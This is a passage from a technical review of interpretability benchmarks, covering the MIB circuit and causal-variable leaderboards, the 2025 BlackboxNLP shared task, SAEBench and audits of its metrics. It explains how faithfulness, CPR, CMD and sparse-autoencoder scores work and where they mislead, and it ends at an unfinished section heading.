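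Some results suggest a real change in the network. Reverse prediction improved for most units. Among the fifth of units that IT predicted best, accuracy in the two directions became nearly equal at intermediate values of α, as it is between monkeys. The network also can't have memorised the recordings, because it never had access to them.

However, the improvement seems to come more from a new way to raise the score than from a better model of IT. Activity with fewer dimensions is easier to predict from 168 sites, whether or not it has become more like the brain's. The score also kept rising after α passed 1, roughly the value earlier research reported for visual cortex. If that value applies here, the networks with the highest two-way scores had moved away from the brain's geometry. Kostousov and colleagues take this to mean that matching the brain's α is not enough to maximise alignment.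 It could equally mean that higher scores no longer indicated a closer resemblance to the brain.

The study is a proof of concept with one architecture, one layer and one set of recordings, and it did not test whether the altered networks still recognise objects or make more human-like mistakes. A simple control would help separate the two readings. After training the ordinary network, the researchers could discard its weaker components until its activity had as few effective dimensions as that of the altered networks, then score it again. If the two-way score rose by as much, the special training would have contributed nothing beyond compression.

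## Scoring methods that locate circuits and variables

A brain score compares a network with recordings of a brain that the researchers only observed. Researchers studying an artificial network can also intervene by setting any activation to any value, rerunning the network on the same input and checking whether its answer changes. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used such interventions to build the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which ranks interpretability methods instead of networks. Developers had often compared new methods with older ones on tests they had designed themselves, so it was hard to tell whether the methods were improving.

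MIB has two tracks, each with its own public leaderboard. One ranks methods for locating a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a particular task. The other ranks methods for locating a causal variable, information the network stores and then uses, such as the digit carried in an addition.

### Intervening instead of predicting

MIB tests language models, which predict the next word of a text. In one much-studied task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary". MIB pairs each sentence with a counterfactual input, a fixed variation that changes the information the task depends on. In this example, "Bob" replaces the second "John", so nothing in the sentence favours Mary over John.

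To test a proposed circuit, the researcher runs the model on the Bob sentence and stores its activations, then runs the original sentence while replacing every activation outside the circuit with the stored one. This procedure is called activation patching. If the model still prefers Mary as strongly as before, the circuit contains what the model needs to make that choice. Because the stored values come from a real sentence, each component receives a value it could have in normal use, which might not be true if the researcher set it to zero.

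Patching avoids some of the problems with brain scores. For example, the units that Grace Lindsay's team found to play no part in identifying objects could still help a regression predict which object was in a picture. Patching those units should leave the network's answer unchanged. The circuit track also needs no fitted mapping, because a circuit is part of the network it is meant to explain. It needs no noise ceiling either, because the network produces the same activations whenever it gets the same input.

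The result still depends on the counterfactual. If a random name replaced "Mary", the test would measure how the model chooses "Mary" over an unrelated name, and a different circuit might be correct. Mueller and colleagues therefore fixed the counterfactuals in advance.

| Task | What the model has to do | Models tested on circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Name the person who receives something | GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 |
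| Arithmetic | Add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | Llama-3.1 |
| Multiple choice | Give the letter of a colour stated in the question | Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) | Answer school science questions | Gemma-2 (easy set), Llama-3.1 (both sets) |

Researchers had already studied the first two tasks extensively. Mueller and colleagues added two that few had studied, so that a method couldn't succeed just by suiting familiar examples. The models range from 117 million weights (GPT-2 Small) to 8 billion (Llama-3.1), all far smaller than today's leading systems. Each model is tested only on tasks it does reasonably well. GPT-2 Small, for example, isn't tested on the multiple-choice questions because it answers only 6 per cent of them correctly, which leaves little for a circuit to explain.

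Developers can build and tune their methods on public data, but the leaderboard uses a private test set. For the name task, the private sentences contain names and objects that don't appear in the public training and test sets. This guards against circuits that work only for particular words. Changing the words doesn't test whether a method also works on other tasks or larger models.

### Two scores for a circuit

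Both circuit scores are based on faithfulness, the share of the model's preference for the right answer that the circuit preserves:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is the model's score for the right answer (Mary in the example) minus its score for the wrong one (John). *N* is the full network, *C* is the network with only the circuit left intact, and ∅ is the network with every component patched. If *m* is 5 for the full network, 1 with everything patched and 4 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75.

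Faithfulness can exceed 1. Some components push the model towards the wrong answer, so a circuit that leaves them out may prefer Mary more strongly than the full model does. Earlier studies disagreed, often without saying so, about whether this was a good result. Mueller and colleagues therefore defined two scores, each of which covers circuits of many sizes:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

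*C*ₖ is the circuit a method selects when it is allowed to keep a share *k* of the network's connections. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. It suits researchers who want to find the components that help with a task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. It suits researchers who want to explain everything the model does on the task, including its mistakes.

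In practice, researchers measure faithfulness at a few sizes and add up the areas between them with the trapezoidal rule, which averages the values at neighbouring sizes and multiplies by the distance between them. Here is an invented example with four sizes:

| | Size 0 | Size 0.1 | Size 0.5 | Size 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.805 | 0.195 |
| Method B | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.24 |

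For method A, CPR is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.805. Method B differs only at size 0.5, where its circuit scores higher than the full model, which improves its CPR but worsens its CMD.

The coarse sampling overstates method B's CMD because the rule ignores the point between sizes 0.1 and 0.5 where the curve crosses 1. If straight lines connect the measurements, the exact area is 0.187, slightly better than method A's. An overshoot to 1.5 would worsen CMD under either calculation.

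The two scores also conflict in real tests. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, discarded connections whose estimated effects were unstable across random resamples of the training data. For Qwen-2.5 on the name task, this raised CPR from 2.26 to 2.62 but worsened CMD from 0.03 to 0.28.

MIB tests circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the network's connections. Because the gaps between the larger sizes are so wide, the three largest (20, 50 and 100 per cent) carry 85 per cent of the weight in the score, while all sizes up to 5 per cent together carry about 7 per cent. Even a method that recovers nothing until it includes the whole network has a CPR of 0.25, roughly what Mueller and colleagues measured for random circuits. If one method finds a perfect circuit with 1 per cent of the connections and another needs 10 per cent, their CPRs differ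 by less than 0.07. That is a small difference on CPR, where leading methods often differ by several tenths, although the smaller circuit would be much easier for a person to study.

### Which methods find circuits

The direct way to find a circuit is to patch one connection at a time and measure how much the gap *m* changes. That takes a separate run for each connection, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a few runs:

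$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_u - a'_u)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

The first factor is the difference between the sending component's output on the original sentence and on the counterfactual. The second is the rate at which *m* changes with the input to the receiving component. The estimate is poor when that rate changes between the two sentences. An improved version uses integrated gradients, which average the rate over several intermediate points, and Mueller and colleagues used five steps.

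They compared these methods with several others. Information flow routes select connections by how similar a component's output is to the next component's input, without intervention. Mask learning trains an adjustable switch for each connection and penalises the number of switches left on. The table gives results for the name task on the public test set. The last column shows results for another network, whose circuit the researchers already knew.

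| Method | GPT-2 CMD | GPT-2 CPR | Qwen-2.5 CMD | Qwen-2.5 CPR | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 1.21 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| With integrated gradients, from inputs | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 | 0.71 |
| With integrated gradients, from activations | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.01 | 1.63 | 0.81 |
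| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Mask learning | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients from the inputs had the best average across all tasks on both scores. Methods that select whole components did worse on CMD, partly because MIB counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, so selecting components quickly uses up the size limit.

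Exact patching led on GPT-2 but did badly on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is so slow. They also note that testing connections one by one can miss interactions between them. For example, two connections might perform the same function, so that removing either one has no effect but removing both severely damages performance.

The known-circuit network is the only one in which researchers can check a circuit against the right answer, because Mueller and colleagues trained it to complete the name sentences with a circuit they had specified in advance. It follows InterpBench, a 2024 collection of networks with known circuits, and has six layers with four attention heads each, the components that move information between words. They score methods on it by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection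 inside the circuit above one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5.

The methods rank differently on this network. Exact patching, which had the lowest CMD on GPT-2, did worse than guessing. Information flow routes matched the method with the best average faithfulness scores, although they did far worse than that method on GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5. A version of attribution patching that replaces activations with their averages came second with 0.78, although its CMD on GPT-2 was a poor 0.29.

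Faithfulness is a proxy for having found the right circuit, and the one direct check gives little support for ranking methods by faithfulness. That check is weak evidence because it uses one small, artificially trained network, and a method that suits this network may not suit an ordinary language model. Mueller and colleagues report only AUROC for the network. Calculating CPR and CMD on it too would show whether these scores favour the methods that recover the true circuit.

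### Locating a variable

For the second track, researchers write a simple causal model of how they think the language model does a task. In the causal model for addition, one variable is the carried digit, which is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If they set it to 0 while adding 17 and 25, the causal model's answer changes from 42 to 32. They then run the language model on 17 + 25, but replace the part of its activations that supposedly stores the carry with the corresponding values from a run on 30 + 47. If the language model also answers 32, the trial is a success. For most tasks, the score is the percentage of successful trials.

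This track adds the RAVEL dataset, which covers the country, continent and language of cities. The table shows results for Llama-3.1, averaged over its layers.

| Features swapped | ARC (easy): answer | ARC (easy): position of answer | Addition: carried digit | RAVEL: country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned for the variable | 88 | 74 | 54 | 58 |
| Selected raw dimensions | 85 | 69 | 47 | 53 |
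| Selected principal components | 84 | 72 | 37 | 48 |
| Selected SAE features | 74 | 55 | 38 | 50 |
| All activations at that point | 68 | 47 | 35 | 47 |

The method in the first row, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses the causal model's answers to learn which directions in the activations store the variable. It therefore has an advantage over the others, which use those answers only to select from a fixed set of features.

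A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. These features are meant to be easier to understand than raw dimensions, but they scored lower in all 16 comparisons, by 1 to 14 percentage points on the layer averages. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than raw dimensions for this purpose.

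This doesn't settle whether SAEs are useful. An SAE reproduces activations imperfectly, and the researchers left the part it missed at its original value. If that part stored some of the variable, the swap was incomplete. The test also covers only variables the researchers had already specified, but people often use SAEs to look for features nobody has thought of.

Low scores are ambiguous in a more basic way, because the causal model in this track is a hypothesis about how the language model works, unlike the known circuit in the InterpBench-style network. No method located the carried digit in Gemma-2 better than chance, and the results for Llama-3.1 were only slightly encouraging. The methods may have failed to find the variable, or the models may do addition without using one.

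### Are neurons readable after all?

Mueller and colleagues call any dimension of an activation vector a "neuron". In their SAE comparison, the neurons were dimensions of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Most other researchers use the word only for the hidden units in a transformer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which process each word's activations separately. Several 2026 studies found these hidden units more interpretable than people had assumed.

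In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits made of hidden units with circuits made of SAE features in Llama-3.1, on a subject-verb agreement task. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the whole MLP block, which mixes the units' contributions. Using the units themselves made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. A better attribution method, RelP, closed the remaining gap with SAE features, and about 200 units were enough for near-perfect faithfulness.

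In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Cammarata describes the audits behind this figure as preliminary and warns against optimising it directly. The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly.

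In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Part 2* (2026), they found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

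Even if individual neurons are readable, a model could use too many of them to follow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

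These findings loosely fit MIB's result, since both suggest that a network's own units are worth re-examining. But the two concern different units and mostly different questions. Cammarata also argues from direct study of image and language models, so the agreement isn't evidence that the benchmark changed the field's direction.

### The 2025 contest

BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, based a contest on MIB in 2025. Teams could submit results from May until 1 August, up to twice a week on the leaderboard (BlackboxNLP, *Shared Task*, 2025). *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports four teams and ten methods, while the Algonauts contest that year ranked 263 entrants. Eight people worked on both the ensembling entry and the only entry in the variable track, and four of the seven people behind the edge-selection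 entry had helped to create MIB. The contest therefore gives little indication of whether MIB appeals to researchers outside the group that built it.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, had the highest CPR scores in the contest on the three model-task pairs they entered. They combined three forms of attribution patching with edge pruning, a slower method that learns which connections the model can do without. The averages for those three pairs on the private test set show what each step added:

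| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (integrated gradients, from inputs) | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Average of three forms of attribution patching | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Edge pruning, starting from attribution scores | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Average of all four | 1.83 | 0.03 |

Averaging the three attribution methods didn't raise the overall CPR, because a loss on multiple choice offset the gains on the name task. About two-thirds of the final improvement came with edge pruning. Averaging helped only after this quite different method was added, whereas the Algonauts teams gained from averaging many versions of one system.

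A circuit that copied the model perfectly at every size would have a CPR of 1, so the rise from 1.59 to 1.83 means that the circuits exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer even more, not that they describe the models better. Mondorf and colleagues chose their edge-pruning settings to minimise CMD minus CPR on validation data. CPR varies much more than CMD between methods, so this rule mostly rewarded a higher CPR, and only CPR improved.

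Nikankin and colleagues, the edge-selection team, kept the standard attribution scores but changed how they built circuits from them. They used integer linear programming to find the set of connections with the highest total score, whereas the usual procedure adds connections one by one, starting from the output. They combined this with a second change for each metric. For CMD, they reserved a share of places for connections that help the model towards the right answer, and for CPR, they discarded unstable connections. On the public test sets, each combination beat the usual procedure on four of six model-task pairs and lost on two. Average CPR rose by about 1 per cent, and average CMD became slightly worse.

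Nikankin and colleagues also found that integer programming was much better than the usual procedure at maximising the total attribution score, but this barely improved faithfulness. Attribution scores are a proxy for how much each connection matters, and optimising them more thoroughly mostly exposed their errors. The researchers suggest that better attribution methods could bring out the full benefit of integer programming.

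Some of the contest's published comparisons are unreliable. Arad and colleagues compare the entries' private-test scores with baseline scores that match the public-test figures in the MIB paper. With MIB's private-test figures, the edge-selection team's CPR gain on the name task disappears for GPT-2 (both scores are 1.89) but remains for Llama-3.1 (2.39 against 2.04). Mondorf and colleagues also seem to report a baseline CMD from a different form of attribution patching. The correct average is probably 0.04, which would give their final method a small gain on CMD too.

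The largest improvements in the variable track came from adding non-linear steps to the training of DAS. For RAVEL on Llama-3.1, the simpler of two versions raised the score for continent from 75 to 84 per cent, for country from 58 to 70 per cent, and for language from 63 to 72 per cent. It did not improve on DAS for the carried digit.

Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible non-linear method can find almost any variable, even one that the model doesn't contain. The same objection applies to flexible regressions in brain scoring. Intervening on the model doesn't remove it, because the method learns which changes to the activations will produce the expected answers. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after a 2009 study in which standard brain-imaging analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. They point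 out that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Applying the contest's non-linear methods to an untrained model would help show how much of their score comes from the methods rather than from what the model has learned.

The leaderboard was still open to new entries when Arad and colleagues published their findings in November 2025. Researchers have continued to use the benchmark since then, including Arora and colleagues, who report that RelP was the best attribution method on MIB. But MIB scores only where a circuit is, and someone still has to work out what its parts do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for AI agents that attempt this step. It builds on InterpBench, whose circuits are known by design. Published expert explanations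 are a less reliable standard because an agent may have memorised them.

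## Scoring sparse autoencoders

MIB found SAE features no better than a network's raw dimensions at locating variables, but people who design SAEs still need to know whether a new design finds better features than the last one. Most of them now use a benchmark called SAEBench for this.

### One step of an SAE

An SAE takes a list of activations *x*, works out how strongly each feature in its dictionary is present, and adds the features back together to rebuild the list:

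$$h = \sigma(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Here *h* holds the feature strengths, σ sets most of them to zero, and each column of *W*_D is the direction that one feature contributes.

In an invented example, an activation has two numbers, (3.1, 3.9), and a dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The dot products of the activation with these directions give strengths of 3.1, 3.9 and 4.98. An SAE that may keep only one feature keeps the third and rebuilds the activation as 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (2.99, 3.98), which is close to the original.

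The first two directions could also have rebuilt the activation exactly, with strengths of 3.1 and 3.9. We can't tell from these numbers whether the language model had stored one concept or two. Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against, so developers have mostly judged SAEs by how closely they rebuild activations with a given number of active features.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) explain in *SAEBench* how this proxy can mislead. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own feature, but we would learn nothing about the model from it. A more common problem is absorption. A feature for words beginning with S may be active on 95 per cent of them but miss an arbitrary 5 per cent, because features for those particular words also encode the initial S, and activating one feature is sparser than activating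 two.

### Several proxies instead of one

SAEBench therefore scores each SAE on eight metrics. Three of them measure reconstruction, absorption and the removal of dangerous biological knowledge. The other five test whether features correspond to separate, recognisable concepts:

- In sparse probing, the researcher takes a labelled concept, such as whether a text is in French, and trains a simple classifier on the one or few SAE features that best indicate it. High accuracy from a single feature suggests that the SAE has isolated the concept.
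- In automated interpretation, a language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a short description of what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict which of a new set of texts activate the feature, and the score is its accuracy.
- For spurious correlation removal (SCR), the researcher trains a classifier on biased data, such as biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. The score is the share of the resulting loss in accuracy that the researcher can undo by setting the features most associated with gender to zero.
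- For targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the researcher trains one classifier for each of several professions and zeroes the features that matter most to one of them. The score is the damage to that classifier minus the average damage to the others.
- For RAVEL, the researcher copies feature values from Tokyo to Paris to make the language model place Paris in Japan. The score averages how often this works and how well the model keeps its other knowledge, such as that people in Paris speak French.

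Unlike Brain-Score's founders, Karvonen and colleagues declined to combine the metrics into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary.

They then scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. In one design, the Matryoshka SAE, the first part of the dictionary must be able to rebuild the activations without the rest. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse than several rivals at reconstruction, so a developer who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected them. But they came first on five of the eight metrics, and their lead grew with the size of the dictionary.

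### Rescoring the same SAE

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audited six of SAEBench's scores: the five above and a newer version of sparse probing. An audit like this can support three different criticisms. A score may be noisy, changing even when the SAE hasn't. It may be repeatable but measure something other than the quality of the features. Or researchers may be picking or adjusting SAEs to raise the score.

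Chanin measured noise by scoring one widely used SAE, trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, five times with different random seeds. The seed affects such things as which features the test samples. If *s* is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs that have each been scored once must differ by more than

$$|\Delta|^{*} = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The factor √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 allows for estimating *s* from only five runs.

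| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, newer version, five features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, ten features zeroed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, ten features zeroed | 0.025 | 0.039 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. Averaging over many seeds would reduce this noise, and Chanin also advises averaging SCR over several seeds. Automated interpretation, RAVEL's main score and both kinds of probing are steady enough that a single run suffices for most comparisons. The pattern was broadly similar on three more SAEs, two of them from other language models.

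### Telling SAEs apart

A consistent score is of little use if every SAE gets the same one. Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, two of them Matryoshka, and scored them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL's main score all improved as training went on. TPP and SCR scores fell for all four SAEs when the tests zeroed 50 or more features, and SCR also fell for two of them at the usual setting of ten.

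Chanin treats the decline as a clear sign of a bad metric. The decline suggests this but doesn't prove it, because further training might improve reconstruction while making absorption worse, in which case a good metric would also decline. Settling the question requires SAEs whose quality is known.

Developers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike than these four. Chanin therefore trained four versions of the Matryoshka design that differed in one setting, with three random starts each, and divided the variation in each score into differences between versions, between random starts, and between checkpoints of the same run. The version accounted for more than 20 per cent of the variation in only seven of 34 scores: four basic statistics about reconstruction and active features, RAVEL's main score, and two settings of the newer probing test. Pure noise reached the 20 per cent level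 in fewer than one in a thousand simulations.

The count of seven should be interpreted carefully. SCR and TPP each appear at seven settings and together supply 14 of the 34 scores, so the 27 failures are far from independent. Three of the four basic statistics are also closely related, since they all measure how well the SAE rebuilds activations. And a metric shouldn't be expected to separate SAEs whose features are equally good. The four versions differed in some way, because reconstruction ranked them in the same order from every random start, but nobody knows whether their features differed in quality.

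The metrics also ranked the SAEs differently. Across the four very different SAEs, the average correlation between two metrics' rankings was 0.44. Across the four similar ones it was 0.08, and sparse probing with one feature and sparse probing with ten gave negatively correlated rankings (−0.4). These correlations are imprecise because each set has only four SAEs, but a developer who tests a small change on one metric still has little reason to expect the same result on the others. Noise explains most of these differences, though metrics that measure different things would differ even without it.

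The newer probing test did best among the scores that go beyond reconstruction. It uses 113 datasets instead of the original's five, and it sets the strength of the classifier's penalty by cross-validation. With one feature, its standard deviation on rescoring was 0.001, against 0.009 for the original. The increase in data is smaller than the dataset counts suggest, because Karvonen and colleagues drew 35 classification tasks from their five datasets. The newer test made both changes at once, so their effects can't be separated in the audit.

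### Checking against known features

To find out whether the scores have the right target, Chanin used artificial activations with known features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, had built a generator that adds up known directions:

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384} c_i\,d_i + b$$

Each *d*ᵢ is the direction of a true feature, and *c*ᵢ is its strength, which is usually zero. The 16,384 directions overlap because they share a space of 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at a time, and most features are rare, though some are common. Many belong to hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is.

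Two measures compare an SAE's features with the true ones. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs the SAE's directions with the true directions and averages how closely they line up. F1 is high only if a feature is active on nearly all the right inputs and few wrong ones. The best SAE, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Ordinary classifiers trained on the right answers reached 0.974.

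Matching pursuit SAEs choose features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They rebuilt the activations best but recovered the true features poorly. As the true directions overlapped more, the SAEs' reconstruction improved while their MCC and F1 scores fell. They used accidental overlaps, much as two wrong directions can rebuild an activation that came from a single feature, so reconstruction was the wrong target here. The scores barely changed between random starts, so noise can't explain the result.

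Chanin then trained 35 SAEs of five designs on this data and ran artificial versions of three SAEBench tests. Sparse probing with 16 features tracked the truth reasonably well, with correlations with MCC of 0.49 for single features and 0.87 for combinations of them. The results for SCR and TPP depended heavily on how many features the test zeroed:

| Features zeroed | SCR's correlation with MCC | TPP's correlation with MCC |
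|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −0.15 | 0.46 |
| 500 | −0.64 | 0.60 |

When the test zeroes 500 features, better SAEs get lower SCR scores, so choosing SAEs by this score would favor worse ones. The scores may drop because a good SAE needs only a few features to represent gender, and zeroing hundreds more destroys information the classifier needs. Even when the test zeroed only ten features, an SAE with perfect features scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

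Chanin recommends dropping both metrics. The case against TPP at its usual setting is strong, since it is very noisy and unrelated to the truth. The case against SCR at ten is weaker, because its correlation with the truth is a respectable 0.65. That correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across three altered versions of the data, but each version had only five trained SAEs. The evidence on TPP at 500 also conflicts, since it correlates well with the truth on artificial data but fell during training on Gemma.

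The recommendation reduces the lead of Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP were two of the five metrics on which they came first. But they also led on MCC and F1 in the artificial data, so there is still evidence, independent of SCR and TPP, that the design finds better features.

Artificial data can show that a method fails under favourable conditions, but not that it works on a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that every feature is a single direction, and they had to guess how many features there are and how they overlap. They also gave their SAEs only 4,096 features because, they argue, real SAEs always have fewer features than there are true ones. This shortage makes an SAE more likely to blend several true features into one. Automated interpretation and RAVEL need real language, so nobody has checked them on artificial data.

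In another check, which complicates the choice of metrics, Chanin shuffled the directions of an SAE's features. Each feature was still active on the same texts but contributed the wrong direction when the SAE rebuilt the activations.

| Score | Original SAE | Directions shuffled | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, newer version | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
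| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

A broken SAE gets a perfect score on the steadiest test in the suite, because the test depends only on when features are active. That is acceptable for detecting concepts, but not for changing a model's behaviour. Without SCR and TPP, RAVEL is the only one of the six tests that detects the fault, though measuring reconstruction would detect it too.

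### Descriptions that fit too easily

Automated interpretation appeals to researchers because they want SAE features that people can understand, and it seems to measure this. In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested it in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE, then tried to identify which highlighted words activated each feature using its description.

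In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, but in the smallest models the trained version scored higher. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word. The scores dropped to near chance, so the test doesn't give everything a high score.

This seems to happen because a random network's activations still preserve information about which word it received. An SAE trained on them finds features that are active on only one or a few words, and these features are very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased in the later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Automated interpretation therefore measures whether a feature is easy to describe, which is the wrong target if the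 aim is to find what a model has learned. Heap and colleagues recommend reporting a random network's score alongside the trained model's.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Pythia-1B. The trained model again scored only slightly higher than the random network on automated interpretation, but sparse probing and SCR separated the two clearly. TPP was higher for the random network, which they attribute to its classifiers being less accurate to begin with. These differences between metrics support their decision to use several.

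SAEBench's version of automated interpretation also has a high baseline. The judge sees 14 texts for each feature, ten chosen at random and four that activate it. If none of the random texts activates the feature, a judge that always answers "no" is right 71 per cent of the time. A score of 0.84 is less than halfway from that baseline to a perfect score.

A description can also be accurate without identifying a single feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two language models. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1 per cent of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" covered 101 features in 18 places in the two models. Identifying one feature among 722 takes log₂ 722 = 9.5 bits of information, and the labels supplied 6.65. The missing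 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features.

The usual score can't detect this problem. Two features that are active on the same test texts and have the same label get the same score, which can be high. McCann proposes testing each label on texts that activate the feature but not its closest neighbour, and on texts that activate the neighbour but not the feature. A label that fits both equally well would then score about 0.5.

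The 82.1 per cent figure probably overstates the difficulty for users. The labels come from a study of particular circuits, and many concern grammatical number, so an unusually large share of the features are similar. McCann also pooled different layers and models, although users know which layer a feature came from. He did not test machine-written labels, but he expects them to collide at least as often. The result still shows that the score is the wrong target, because it rewards a true description when the user may need a distinctive one. McCann cites Goodhart's law and argues that optimising the score will push language models towards generic descriptions, which is a reasonable prediction, but he did not observe this.

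Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid written descriptions of features, which removes the quality of the description as a source of error. A person or a language model sees five short texts, four of which activate the feature, and has to find the intruder. People succeeded 65 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, and their scores for 56 features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test probably wouldn't solve the problem of random networks, since the intruder is easy to spot when a feature is active on a single word.

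### Interpretable features and useful ones

Some researchers steer a language model with SAE features by adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (October 2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether SAEs with higher interpretation scores are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and scored them with SAEBench's automated interpretation score. They measured steering with AxBench, in which a language model judges whether the text expresses the intended concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

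The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.298 (95 per cent interval 0.16 to 0.42). In about 65 per cent of SAE pairs, the SAE with the higher interpretation score was also better for steering, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and disappeared among those with many active features.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word, which raised steering scores considerably. They report that the link with interpretability disappeared, at −0.07. But they compared interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the final steering score. If one SAE improves from 0.10 to 0.25 and another from 0.20 to 0.40, the first has the larger percentage gain, but the second still has the higher score. Interpretability could therefore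 still predict the final score.

The weak overall link between interpretation and steering scores suggests that the interpretation score is the wrong target for choosing an SAE for steering. This isn't a defect in the interpretation score, because nobody designed it to predict steering. Some of the weakness must also be noise, since each steering score is based on 100 features and five held-out instructions.

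### Has anyone chased the scores?

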